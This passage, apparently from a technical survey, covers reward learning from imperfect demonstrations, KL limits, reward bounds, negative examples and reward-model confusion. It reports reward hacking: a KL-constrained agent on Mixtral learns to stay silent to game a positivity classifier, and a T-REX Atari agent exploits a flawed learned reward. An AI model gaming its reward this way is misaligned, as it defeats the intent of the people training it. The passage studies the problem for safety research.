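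Correcting the labels may not be enough if the harm is common. Li and colleagues warn that pessimistic learners can pick up social biases from their data and that relabeling the rewards doesn't easily remove them. If nearly every record shows an unfair decision, the data covers the fair alternative poorly.

Finally, a robot can keep to recorded behavior only if the record includes something it can still do. If the road and the alley both close, the earlier rule gives the bridge and the garden the same score. The robot can stop and ask for help, which is fine at a depot gate but may be dangerous in the middle of a busy road. Outside toy examples, almost every situation is new in some detail, since no two camera images are identical. Engineers therefore rarely restrict a robot to exactly what was recorded. They train a model to predict what people would do, then limit how far another system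 may depart from those predictions.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

The usual limit is on the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(a)/\beta(a)\big)$ over the actions that the new policy $\pi$ takes, where $\beta$ is the base policy. If the new policy always takes an action that has probability $p$ under the base policy, the divergence is $\log(1/p)$. If the base policy matched the behavior of the drivers, who never enter the garden, the divergence of any policy that enters it would be infinite, so any finite limit would keep the robot out.

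An imitator trained on finite data is less certain and might give the garden a probability of 1 in 10,000. A robot that always goes there would then have a divergence of only 9.2 from the imitator. (A chi-squared penalty would be about 10,000, because it grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm.) Training barely corrects the imitator's error because it penalizes divergence in the other direction, from the drivers to the imitator, where the error adds just 0.0001.

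Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this problem persists even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator starts with every computable account of how people behave. It gives each account a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that describes it, and updates the weights using people's recorded actions. They also assume that the reward is flawed, so that a policy earning close to the maximum is dangerous.

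The proof uses accounts in which people's behavior changes at a particular event. One account of the drivers is that they take the road whenever it is open. Another is that they do this until the first day the road is closed, and from then on do whatever maximizes the robot's reward. If the road has never closed, both accounts fit the logs equally well, and recording more ordinary trips won't help distinguish them. The second account needs a somewhat longer program, so it gets less weight, but still more than zero. When the road closes, the robot can act as the second account predicts the drivers would. It incurs a penalty once for the switch and almost none afterward.

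The theorem says that, for an event $E$ that has never happened before and any target value $v$ below the maximum, some policy earns more than $v$ after the event while keeping its divergence from the imitator $\xi$ below

$$K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d,$$

apart from a conversion of units. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the reward, $v\,\xi$ is the target multiplied by the imitator's probability of the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The bound doesn't depend on how careful the people were. More data helps only by using up the simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the bound extremely slowly.

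This shows that a dangerous policy with low divergence exists, but not that training will find it. To test that, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of Mixtral, an open language model that is now far behind the best ones. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and another copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. The reward was an automatic classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. A hard limit kept the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm).

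When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. As judge, GPT-3.5 picked the teacher written by plain Mixtral over the 10-nat agent in 85 percent of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in 89 percent. The effect was no weaker in longer conversations, even though the average divergence per word was lower.

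A limit of 10 nats allows a policy to concentrate on behavior that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that teachers in the training data fell silent like this even that often, but nobody counted. The experiment supports the claim that simple behavior people wouldn't show can fit within such a limit. It doesn't test whether the most rewarding policies are usually simple, and the behavior it found is rude but not catastrophic. A stronger imitator might also give such behavior less probability, but a stronger optimizer would be better at finding any that remained.

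The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* makes a similar point informally, that the KL penalty keeps a model's sentences sounding natural but doesn't stop the model from arguing for a bad plan.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps every account of how people act that is still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these accounts assigns to it. If the true account is among them, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people do, so anything people would never do gets zero. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose the road closes, and drivers take the alley in one plausible account and the garden in another. Each route gets zero, so the robot asks for help. Such requests become rare over time, since the sum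 of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But no one knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it.

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan stops working once you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another argues that people can judge results well beyond their own behavior. For example, they might reward a system for curing malaria even if they would never have taken its intermediate steps. A different commenter doubts that this gives rewards an advantage, because where past rewards reliably guide a new case, past behavior probably does too. The bridge example supports the objection to the plan, since customers could recognize a faster delivery that no driver would have made. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and say that their approach aims to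 avoid catastrophe, not to get the best possible performance.

### Bounding the reward from both sides

An upper bound on the reward can help in a way that a lower bound can't. Suppose the company knows that the road is worth 1 and that every trip is worth between −5 and 1.3. Many customers have compared the road with the alley, and the 100 unanimous answers from the earlier example put the garden's value at least 3.5 below the road's, but the company hasn't asked anyone about the bridge.

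| Route | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 1 | 1 |
| Alley | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Bridge | −5 | 1.3 |
| Garden | −5 | −2.5 |

The bridge and the garden have the same lower bound, but the garden's upper bound is below the alley's lower bound, so the company can rule out the garden. The bridge is still unknown, so a cautious robot would avoid it for now, but the company can see that it would be worth asking about.

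Whether such bounds can be tight enough in realistic settings is an open question. In AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, the problem is to learn a true reward $R^*$ that depends on a hidden state of the world, when the system has only its observations and occasional human labels. If the data can't identify $R^*$, the agenda asks, can a learner at least find bounds

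$$\underline R \le R^* \le \overline R$$

that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions? The hidden state makes this harder than the table suggests. People care about things such as suffering and biodiversity, which a system has to infer from what it observes, and two situations that look the same to its sensors may differ in exactly those respects.

How tight the bounds must be depends on the alternatives. If the only other route is a detour worth −3, an upper bound of −2.5 no longer rules out the garden. The bounds also have to be correct. If we wrongly assume that the drivers knew about the bridge, its upper bound will be too low, but the robot will only miss a shortcut. A more serious error is possible if a customer judged the garden from an incomplete clip. The garden's lower bound could then be too high, and the robot would treat the garden as safe.

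AISI also lists the related problem of finding an algorithm that limits its losses when some mistakes are irreversible and the true environment is not among those the algorithm considers. AISI knows of no earlier work on this problem. A robot in that position can't count on its bounds to contain the truth, and it may make an irreversible mistake before it can correct them.

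## What do examples of unwanted behavior add?

The upper bound that ruled out the garden came from 100 customers who all preferred the road. Suppose instead that one driver cut through the garden, and the company kept the trip in its logs and labeled it unwanted. This negative example provides data on an action that careful drivers don't take. What a learner can infer from it depends on how the trip came about and what the label means.

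### Four kinds of negative evidence

| Evidence | Example at the gate | What a learner can infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | A driver misses the turn into the alley and ends up in the flower beds | The result was bad by the driver's own standards | Which step went wrong |
| Deliberately bad behavior | A driver crosses simulated flower beds to show the robot what to avoid | The driver considers this bad | Any harm the driver didn't think of |
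| Ranked imperfect behavior | Road above alley, alley above garden | Which trip is better | By how much, and whether any of them is good |
| Behavior with a known bound | Road trips are at most 0.3 worse than the best route | No route is worth more than 1.3 | Which route is best |

A failed attempt still contains evidence of the person's goal. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, used failed human demonstrations to teach robots what to avoid. Someone first had to sort the failures into those that overshot the goal and those that fell short, and this sorting also suggests where the goal lies. Deliberately bad behavior doesn't suggest where the goal lies, but Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, point out that it can be easier to produce than a success.

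Failures, bad demonstrations and rankings cover only recorded trips. A bound compares those trips with the best possible one, so it also limits how good untried routes, including the bridge, can be.

### What one garden trip settles

A weak label only ranks the garden trip below a road trip. Any reward that fits it gives the garden less than 1, which rules out the all-zero reward and the straight line through the road and the alley, which gave the garden 2. But a garden reward of 0.9 fits as well as −5, and with 0.9 the robot would still go through the garden if the road closed. The label also doesn't separate the turn from the damage, because it covers the whole trip.

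The label can change what the learner predicts for the bridge, even though it contains no direct information about the bridge. Suppose a customer rates the garden trip −5, the road 1 and the alley 0.7. A learner given each trip's duration and whether it crossed flowers can keep its value of 0.05 for each minute saved. That alone would give the garden trip 2, so the learner adds a penalty of 7 for crossing flowers to match the rating of −5. It then correctly predicts 1.3 for the bridge.

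A learner given only the durations has to fit the same three ratings with a function of time. A parabola through them gives the bridge about 0.33, less than the alley gets. Both learners fit every rating perfectly and keep the robot out of the garden, but the one given only durations has learned that fast trips are bad.

### Matching successes and avoiding failures

Shiarlis and colleagues extended a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, which looks for a reward whose noisy policy matches the average features of the expert's trips. Their version also favors policies whose features differ from those of labeled failures. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that their method concentrates on fitting the successes first and turns to the failures later. This order seems sensible because garden trips also end at the customer's door, so a robot that avoided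 everything about them would never deliver a parcel.

On simulated and real-robot data, Shiarlis and colleagues found that their method learned faster and generalized better than the original, especially when successes were few. Their method needs labels for both kinds of trip and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Xie, Li and Zhang, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead turn each failure into an inequality that the reward must satisfy.

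Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, do without labeled successes. Their learner has a small set of undesirable trips and a large unlabeled set that mixes good and bad ones. It solves

$$\min_{\pi}\min_{r}\ \Big\{\mathbb E_{\rho^{\mathrm{UN}}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}[r(s,a)] - H(\pi) + \psi(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\rho^{\mathrm{UN}}$ is the occupancy of the undesirable data, $\rho_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy, $H$ is a bonus for varied choices, and $\psi$ regularizes the reward. The reward should be low on the undesirable data and high on what the policy does. Ordinary imitation trains the reward to expose differences from the expert and the policy to remove them, whereas UNIQ trains both to increase the difference from the undesirable data.

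A few labeled trips give poor estimates, so UNIQ reweights the unlabeled data by the ratio

$$\tau(s,a) = \frac{\rho^{\mathrm{UN}}(s,a)}{\rho^{\mathrm{MIX}}(s,a)},$$

where $\rho^{\mathrm{MIX}}$ is the occupancy of the unlabeled data. Suppose the unlabeled logs contain 79 road trips, 20 garden trips and one bridge trip, and every labeled trip went through the garden. The ratio is then 1/0.2 = 5 for the garden and 0 for the other two.

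A robot can't learn where to go just by avoiding bad behavior. If the bad examples show driving through the garden, driving into the river is also very different from them. UNIQ avoids this problem in its last step, where the policy copies actions from the unlabeled data and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. This is closer to selective copying than to learning a reward for use in another town.

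Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on simulated robots that earn a return for doing their task and incur costs for unsafe steps. They called a trajectory undesirable if its total cost exceeded a threshold. These are the results when the unlabeled data held 400 safe trajectories and 1,600 undesirable ones:

| Task | Return, copying all data | Return, UNIQ | Cost, copying all data | Cost, UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
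| Point-Goal | 27.1 | 23.4 | 48.8 | 27.1 |
| Car-Goal | 34.1 | 27.9 | 52.0 | 31.0 |
| Point-Button | 29.2 | 10.3 | 118.7 | 19.1 |
| Car-Button | 21.0 | 5.1 | 191.4 | 65.8 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost of the six methods on every task. SafeDICE, an earlier method for the same problem, barely improved on copying. But UNIQ also lost 65 and 76 percent of the return on the two button tasks. Hoang and colleagues explain that avoiding the undesired actions left no high-return options. Some of that loss comes from acting safely, since the unsafe trajectories in those tasks earned much more than the safe ones.

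Experiments with UNIQ also varied the number of labeled trajectories from 25 to 500. More labels generally lowered the cost, and UNIQ's cost could fall below that of a policy that copied only the safe trajectories. This suggests the bad examples added information that the good ones lacked. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) trains a policy to match expert demonstrations while avoiding undesirable ones.

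### Which steps to blame

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an undesirable trajectory may contain good actions. The garden trip includes leaving the depot, braking for a pedestrian and parking at the customer's door. Successful trips contain these steps too, so a learner that compares successes with failures can learn that they are acceptable. It has more trouble learning this about a harmless step that occurs only in failures, such as turning onto the garden path.

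Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, use timing to assign blame. They consider tasks with trap states, from which no action can lead to the goal. Once a robot has pushed an object off the table, for example, it can't finish the job. They assume that every failed attempt ends in such a state, so later steps are more likely to be part of the failure. The weight of step $t$ in a trajectory of $T$ steps is

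$$w(t) = 1-(1-p_t)^t, \qquad p_t = (e^{\alpha t}-1)/(e^{\alpha T}-1).$$

Here $p_t$ is the assumed chance of entering a trap at step $t$, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates near the end. With ten steps and $\alpha = 0.5$, the weight is 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5, 0.97 at step 8 and 1 at the end. A network then learns to predict $+w(t)$ for states in successes and $-w(t)$ for states in failures.

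The method earned an average return of 253 on a maze with hidden traps, compared with 196 for the best alternative. On a harder maze it earned 201, compared with 114. Using successes and failures together worked better than using either alone, and time weights worked better than labeling every step +1 or −1. The agent also found a shortcut that no demonstration had shown. It could do this because it kept practicing in the maze, collecting its own failures and updating the reward, which an offline learner can't do.

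Assigning blame by timing would give the wrong result for the garden trip. The damage happens partway through, but the trip ends at the customer's door, so the door gets more blame than the flower beds. Successful trips would cancel the blame on the door, but they wouldn't move it to the flower beds. When harm doesn't stop the task, people may have to mark the harmful step themselves.

### Extrapolating from a ranking

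Ranking trips doesn't require deciding which ones count as failures. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a reward network to give higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of short segments, so a few ranked recordings yield thousands of training pairs. Another algorithm then learns to maximize this reward by trial and error in the environment.

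For each of eight Atari games, they ranked 12 recordings of partly trained agents by their true scores. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games, sometimes by a lot:

| Game | Best recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

These scores show that a learner can infer what people were trying to do from poor examples alone, but some of the learned rewards were flawed. In Q\*bert, the reward predicted true scores badly, and the agent succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that was absent from the recordings. In Pong, the reward favored long games without a clear winner. The agent scored nothing in Hero, probably because the reward extrapolated poorly.

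The rankings don't have to be perfect. On the one-legged hopper, T-REX still worked when up to about 15 percent of the pairs were ranked wrongly. When Brown and colleagues hired people online to compare the Atari recordings, the labels were right for 63 to 88 percent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the human ranking as well. Its method, D-REX, trains a copy of the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random choice to it, and ranks the noisier copies lower. Whatever becomes more common as the noise grows tends to get a low reward. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not decline steadily with noise in complex tasks.

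At the depot gate it does decline, because a random choice among the four routes is worth −0.5 on average. But the noisy copies take the bridge exactly as often as the garden at every noise level. A learner that gives each route its own value therefore can't use the ranking to tell the two apart, and it gives the bridge the same low reward as the garden.

Brown, Goo and Niekum also give a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

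$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal D) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best policy. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how differently the learned and best policies use the features, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest reward error in any state, recorded or not. The drivers average 0.994 and the bridge is worth 1.3, so the left side is 0.306. In a one-step version of the problem, even if $\epsilon_\Phi$ were zero, the inequality would hold only if the reward were wrong by at most about 0.15 on every route. A ranking of road trips and alley trips can't ensure that the error is that small for the garden.

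Each comparison cuts the space of possible rewards in two and rules out one side. Brown and colleagues show that seven random cuts are enough to remove 99 percent of the space. But real comparisons aren't random, so many may rule out the same rewards.

### Putting a bound on each demonstrator

A person may know roughly how good each driver is without being able to rank them, perhaps because each knows a different part of town. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for a number $\epsilon^k$ that limits how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible policy. Under a reward $r$, the shortfall of a demonstrator with occupancy $d$ is the earlier measure of how well a reward fits an expert, here written as

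$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d) = \max_{d'} r^\top d' - r^\top d,$$

where $r^\top d$ is the average reward per step and $d'$ ranges over every occupancy possible in the environment. Each demonstrator adds one constraint, and the rewards that satisfy all of them form the joint feasible reward set:

$$\mathcal R(\mathcal D) = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K}\big\{r : \mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d^k)\le \epsilon^k\big\}.$$

A linear program can describe this set. It looks for a reward together with a number $v(s)$ for each state such that

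$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')\mid s,a] \quad\text{for every } s,a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[v(s_0)] - r^\top d^k \le \epsilon^k \quad\text{for every } k.$$

The upper line makes $v$ at least as high as the value of the best policy. The lower line keeps each demonstrator within its declared distance of $v$ at the starting state $s_0$. Solving the program requires knowing where every action leads, including actions nobody took. The practical version for large problems checks the upper line only on recorded steps.

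At the depot gate, declaring the road drivers optimal ($\epsilon = 0$) would again rule out the true reward, which fits only if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.3. With $\epsilon = 1$, the straight-line reward that gives the garden 2 also fits. The company would therefore have to choose an $\epsilon$ from 0.3 up to just under 1 without knowing about the bridge.

These constraints also can't express that something is bad. A driver who takes the garden route falls 6.3 short of the best, so that driver's constraint requires only that the garden be at most 6.3 below the best route. This keeps the learner from underrating the garden too much, while the road driver's constraint keeps the learner from overrating it. To record that the garden is bad, the company has to add a comparison, such as that road trips are at least 3.5 better. Kim and colleagues allow such comparisons as further linear constraints.

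### When another demonstrator narrows the set

A new constraint can never enlarge the set, but it may remove nothing. Let $\mathcal Z$ be the state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the new demonstrator's visits that fall outside it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set gets strictly smaller if

$$\epsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal Z|},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the new demonstrator's declared level. If the earlier data cover 40 pairs and 20 percent of the new visits are elsewhere, the declared level has to be below 0.2/40 = 0.005. This number is so small partly because they scale rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1 over all pairs.

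To prove it, they build a reward that gives 1/40 to each of the 40 old pairs and nothing to any other. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward and earns 0.025. The new one makes only 80 percent of its visits to those pairs and earns 0.02. If its declared shortfall is less than the 0.005 difference, this reward can't be right, so the new demonstrator rules out the idea that only the old behavior has value, as a trusted driver who crossed the bridge would.

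The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A new demonstrator helps exactly when $\epsilon'$ is less than the largest shortfall that any reward still in the set gives them, so a demonstrator who visits nothing new can also help.

### Learning from demonstrators who are all flawed

Kim and colleagues then ask when the set contains only rewards that make the truly best policy, with occupancy $d^*$, nearly optimal. One theorem applies when the demonstrators' behavior, or some blend of it, is close to $d^*$. Another relies on coverage instead and doesn't require any demonstrator to behave like the best policy.

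Suppose a wrong reward $\tilde r$ makes the best policy fall short by more than $\delta$. The theorem requires that there be a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$ under which $d^*$ is optimal, such that

$$(\tilde r-r')^\top(d^*-d^k)>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon^k-\delta \le \mathrm{SubOpt}(r',d^k)\le\epsilon^k.$$

In words, $\tilde r$ favors the best policy over demonstrator $k$ even more than $r'$ does, and under $r'$ the demonstrator is already almost as bad as its declared level allows. The shortfall under the wrong reward is then

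$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r,d^k) = \underbrace{\mathrm{SubOpt}(\tilde r,d^*)}_{>\,\delta} + \underbrace{(\tilde r-r')^\top(d^*-d^k)}_{>\,0} + \underbrace{\mathrm{SubOpt}(r',d^k)}_{\ge\,\epsilon^k-\delta} > \epsilon^k.$$

This breaks demonstrator $k$'s constraint, so $\tilde r$ isn't in the set. If every such $\tilde r$ breaks at least one demonstrator's constraint, no reward in the set makes the best policy fall short by more than $\delta$.

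The quality of the demonstrators still matters. Suppose we mix a reward that is positive only on one pair the best policy never visits with a constant reward, until no policy can fall short by more than the smallest declared level. Every demonstrator then satisfies its constraint, but the best policy falls short by that full amount because it never collects the extra reward (provided some policy can visit the pair often enough). So if the most reliable demonstrator has a declared level of 0.1, extra coverage generally can't bring the guarantee below 0.1. A tight guarantee requires at least one demonstrator to earn nearly as much reward as the best policy, though the demonstrators can behave very differently from it.

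In the first experiment, agents crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden portals that served as shortcuts. An agent that didn't know about a portal acted as if it weren't there. The table gives the shortfall of the best policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps. The comparison method fits the maximum-entropy model to all the demonstrations.

| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
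|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different single portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the last two rows, no demonstrator is close to optimal. For every portal, 19 of the 20 agents walk past it, and the maximum-entropy method tends to count this as evidence that the portal isn't worth using. The declared levels allow for agents not knowing about a portal, so one agent that uses it can count for more than 19 that don't. The same approach could handle the drivers' ignorance of the bridge, but only if at least one driver had crossed it.

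All the declared levels in this experiment were 0.1, yet the final shortfall was 0.043. The result is better than the guarantee because it concerns a single reward. As in the 2024 linear program, Kim and colleagues choose the reward with the largest gap between the demonstrators and a policy known to be bad, so a negative example also helps in choosing the reward.

In another experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, learned to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five tool calls. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder in place of the others. The model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name 63.7 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 percent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 percent, worse than guessing. Here too the learner had an explicit bad example, an answer with placeholders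 for every tool.

Rankings can fail in cases where bounds succeed. In a counterexample by Kim and colleagues, adapted here to a gate without the bridge, one driver takes the road, two nearly always take the alley and one takes the garden. The data contain three comparisons, each ranking one of the other drivers above the garden driver. If the learner has a fixed amount of reward to distribute, the best fit gives all of it to the alley, because two comparisons favor the alley and only one favors the road. The example depends on a missing comparison, since the best fit would favor the road if the data also ranked the road driver above the two alley drivers.

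In practice the declared levels may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose levels and tightening them while checking performance on validation data, which requires another way to judge the resulting behavior. They also propose a penalty on pairs that no demonstrator visited. This keeps the robot out of the garden but rules out the bridge again.

### Bad behavior needs coverage of its own

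Wrong labels do the most damage where data are scarce. The unlabeled logs in the earlier example contain 79 road trips, 20 garden trips and one bridge trip. Suppose the company labels nine garden trips undesirable and, by mistake, the bridge trip too. UNIQ's ratio is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for the garden and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the bridge, so the bridge counts as more typical of bad behavior than the garden. If the mislabeled trip had been a road trip instead, the road's ratio would be only 0.13.

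Even correct labels cover only some of the ways to go wrong. There are usually far more bad ways to deliver a parcel than good ones. If 50 kinds of damage were equally common among failures, 50 labeled failures would miss about 18 of them on average, and seeing all 50 kinds would take about 225 failures, or more if some kinds were rarer than others. UNIQ's tests avoided most of this difficulty because the bad trajectories in both the labeled and unlabeled data came from agents trained in the same way, without regard to cost.

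The gaps matter more when a robot optimizes the reward, because once a label rules out the garden, the robot switches to whatever now scores highest. Under the straight-line reward, a 12-minute route across a playground would score 1.9. If the company labeled that too, the robot would take the next fastest route. Every harmful shortcut faster than the 24-minute bridge route would need its own label before the robot chose the bridge, unless the learner could recognize what the harmful shortcuts have in common.

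## Can shared features and pretraining fill the gaps?

The shortcuts through the garden and the playground both damage things people care about. A learner that represents damage as a single quantity could learn from one kind of harm to avoid others. If the reward depends only on speed and damage, the learner has just two weights to find, even in a town with a million street corners. The data then have to vary in speed and damage, but they don't have to include every corner.

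### Covering features instead of places

Let the features $\phi(\tau)$ of a trip be its speed and its damage. Speed is the time saved compared with the road, in units of ten minutes, and damage is 1 if the van drives over flowers and 0 otherwise. The features are then (−0.6, 0) for the alley, (0, 0) for the road, (0.6, 0) for the bridge and (2, 1) for the garden. The true weights are 0.5 for speed and −7 for damage, which puts the garden 6 below the road, as before.

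For rewards of this linear kind, Zhu and colleagues measure coverage with a matrix built from the comparisons. If $x_i$ is the difference in features between the two trips in comparison $i$, the matrix and the coverage coefficient of a target trip are

$$\Sigma_D = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top, \qquad C = \sqrt{z^\top \Sigma_D^{-1} z}, \qquad z = \phi(\text{target}) - \phi(\text{reference}).$$

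The coefficient is large if the target differs from the reference in ways the compared trips rarely differed. The error in the target's estimated advantage is at most $C$ times a factor that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference, which here means the road.

Suppose customers have compared only the road and the alley. Every difference is (0.6, 0), so

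$$\Sigma_D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bridge differs from the road by (0.6, 0) and has a coefficient of 1, so the data cover it perfectly even though nobody has ever crossed it. The garden differs from the road by (2, 1), and its coefficient is infinite because of the 0 in the lower right corner. The answers show that 0.6 units of speed are worth 0.3, so the weight on speed is 0.5. The weight on damage stays unknown no matter how many such comparisons there are.

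Zhu and colleagues add a small number $\lambda$ to the diagonal so that the matrix always has an inverse. This makes the garden's coefficient finite, at about $1/\sqrt\lambda$. But the best choice of $\lambda$ shrinks as $1/n$, so the coefficient grows as $\sqrt n$ and cancels the benefit of the extra data.

The solution is to vary the damage. The company could show customers two simulated road trips of equal length, one of which runs over a flower bed. These are the coefficients for different mixtures of questions, where the playground route takes 12 minutes and counts as the same amount of damage as the garden:

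| Comparisons in the data | Bridge | Garden | Playground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road and alley only | 1.0 | infinite | infinite |
| 1 in 100 varies the damage | 1.0 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 1 in 10 varies the damage | 1.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

One question in a hundred is enough to make the garden's coefficient finite, and it does the same for the playground, which appears in no question at all. (A few bent stems would make a better question than a flattened bed, on which people would rarely disagree.)

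The same idea works in offline reinforcement learning with recorded rewards. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) assumes that the data cover every feature dimension, which lets its guarantee hold against all policies at once. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) gives a guarantee whose coverage condition depends only on how features vary, not on ratios between how often a policy and the data visit each state.

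Some environments can't provide the necessary variation. For example, drivers in a town without flower beds can't teach a robot about flower beds, however many trips they make. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that what a learner can identify about a reward depends on which feature differences are possible in the environment. In its example, a reward learned in one grid world works in a second, but a reward learned in the second can fail in the first.

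This all depends on having the right features. If the learner has separate features for flowers and playgrounds, questions about flowers leave the playground uncovered. If the bridge is also dangerous in high wind and the learner has no feature for that, the bridge's coefficient of 1 is misleading. More detailed features reduce this risk but leave more weights to learn. Zhu and colleagues prove that with $d$ features, no method can in general reduce the loss faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

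### When reward models learn the wrong feature

Neural networks learn their own features, and these may predict people's answers only in the training data. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated robot arms. They recorded 324 trajectories from a trained expert policy, replacing between 0 and 100 percent of its actions with random ones. They labeled all 52,326 possible pairs of trajectories using the true reward, so the labels contained no human mistakes.

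| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards also scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the problem was not that the robots had trained poorly.

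In nearly all the recorded trajectories for the feeding task, the spoon stayed in front of the patient's face. There, moving the spoon toward the back of the head also moves it closer to the mouth, so the two features are almost indistinguishable. The reward model learned to favor the backward movement, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

This dataset was broad by the usual standards, ranging from expert to completely random behavior. But a randomly moving arm rarely ends up behind someone's head, so the data lacked the one variation that would have corrected the error. More comparisons of the same kind helped in some tasks. As the number of comparisons increased from 780 to 7,140 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6 to 44 to 60 percent, but success at scratching never exceeded about 1 percent. The problem remained even when Tien and colleagues added comparisons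 of the robot's own latest behavior over 50 rounds.

A missing feature can be just as harmful. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97 to 4 percent. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time, even without seeing the food. A reward model may therefore need more information to judge a task than a robot needs to perform it.

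Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built the confusion in deliberately. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick or pull it and always blue when it had to push or place it. In testing, they swapped the colors. The table shows how often reward models working from camera images still preferred the correct trajectory:

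| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| All four tasks together | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| All four, with stated reasons | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

An accuracy of 5 percent means the model relied almost entirely on color. Combining the tasks helps because no single color then predicts the right answer.

The method in the last row adds a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and turns it into a direction in the model's internal representation. It then requires the part of each trajectory along that direction to explain the preference, and the rest to score about equally for both trajectories. In a version without images, increasing the comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods that used no reasons or used them more simply. The full method kept improving, and still worked fairly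 well when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. A program generated both the preferences and the reasons, so the results don't show how well the method works with people's vaguer explanations.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why more data alone can't fix such errors. It identifies two ways for a model to pick up an irrelevant feature. The preferred option may have more of the feature on average, as when people tend to prefer the longer of two answers, or the feature may vary together with something that does matter. Both patterns come from the data source, so they remain even with unlimited data from that source.

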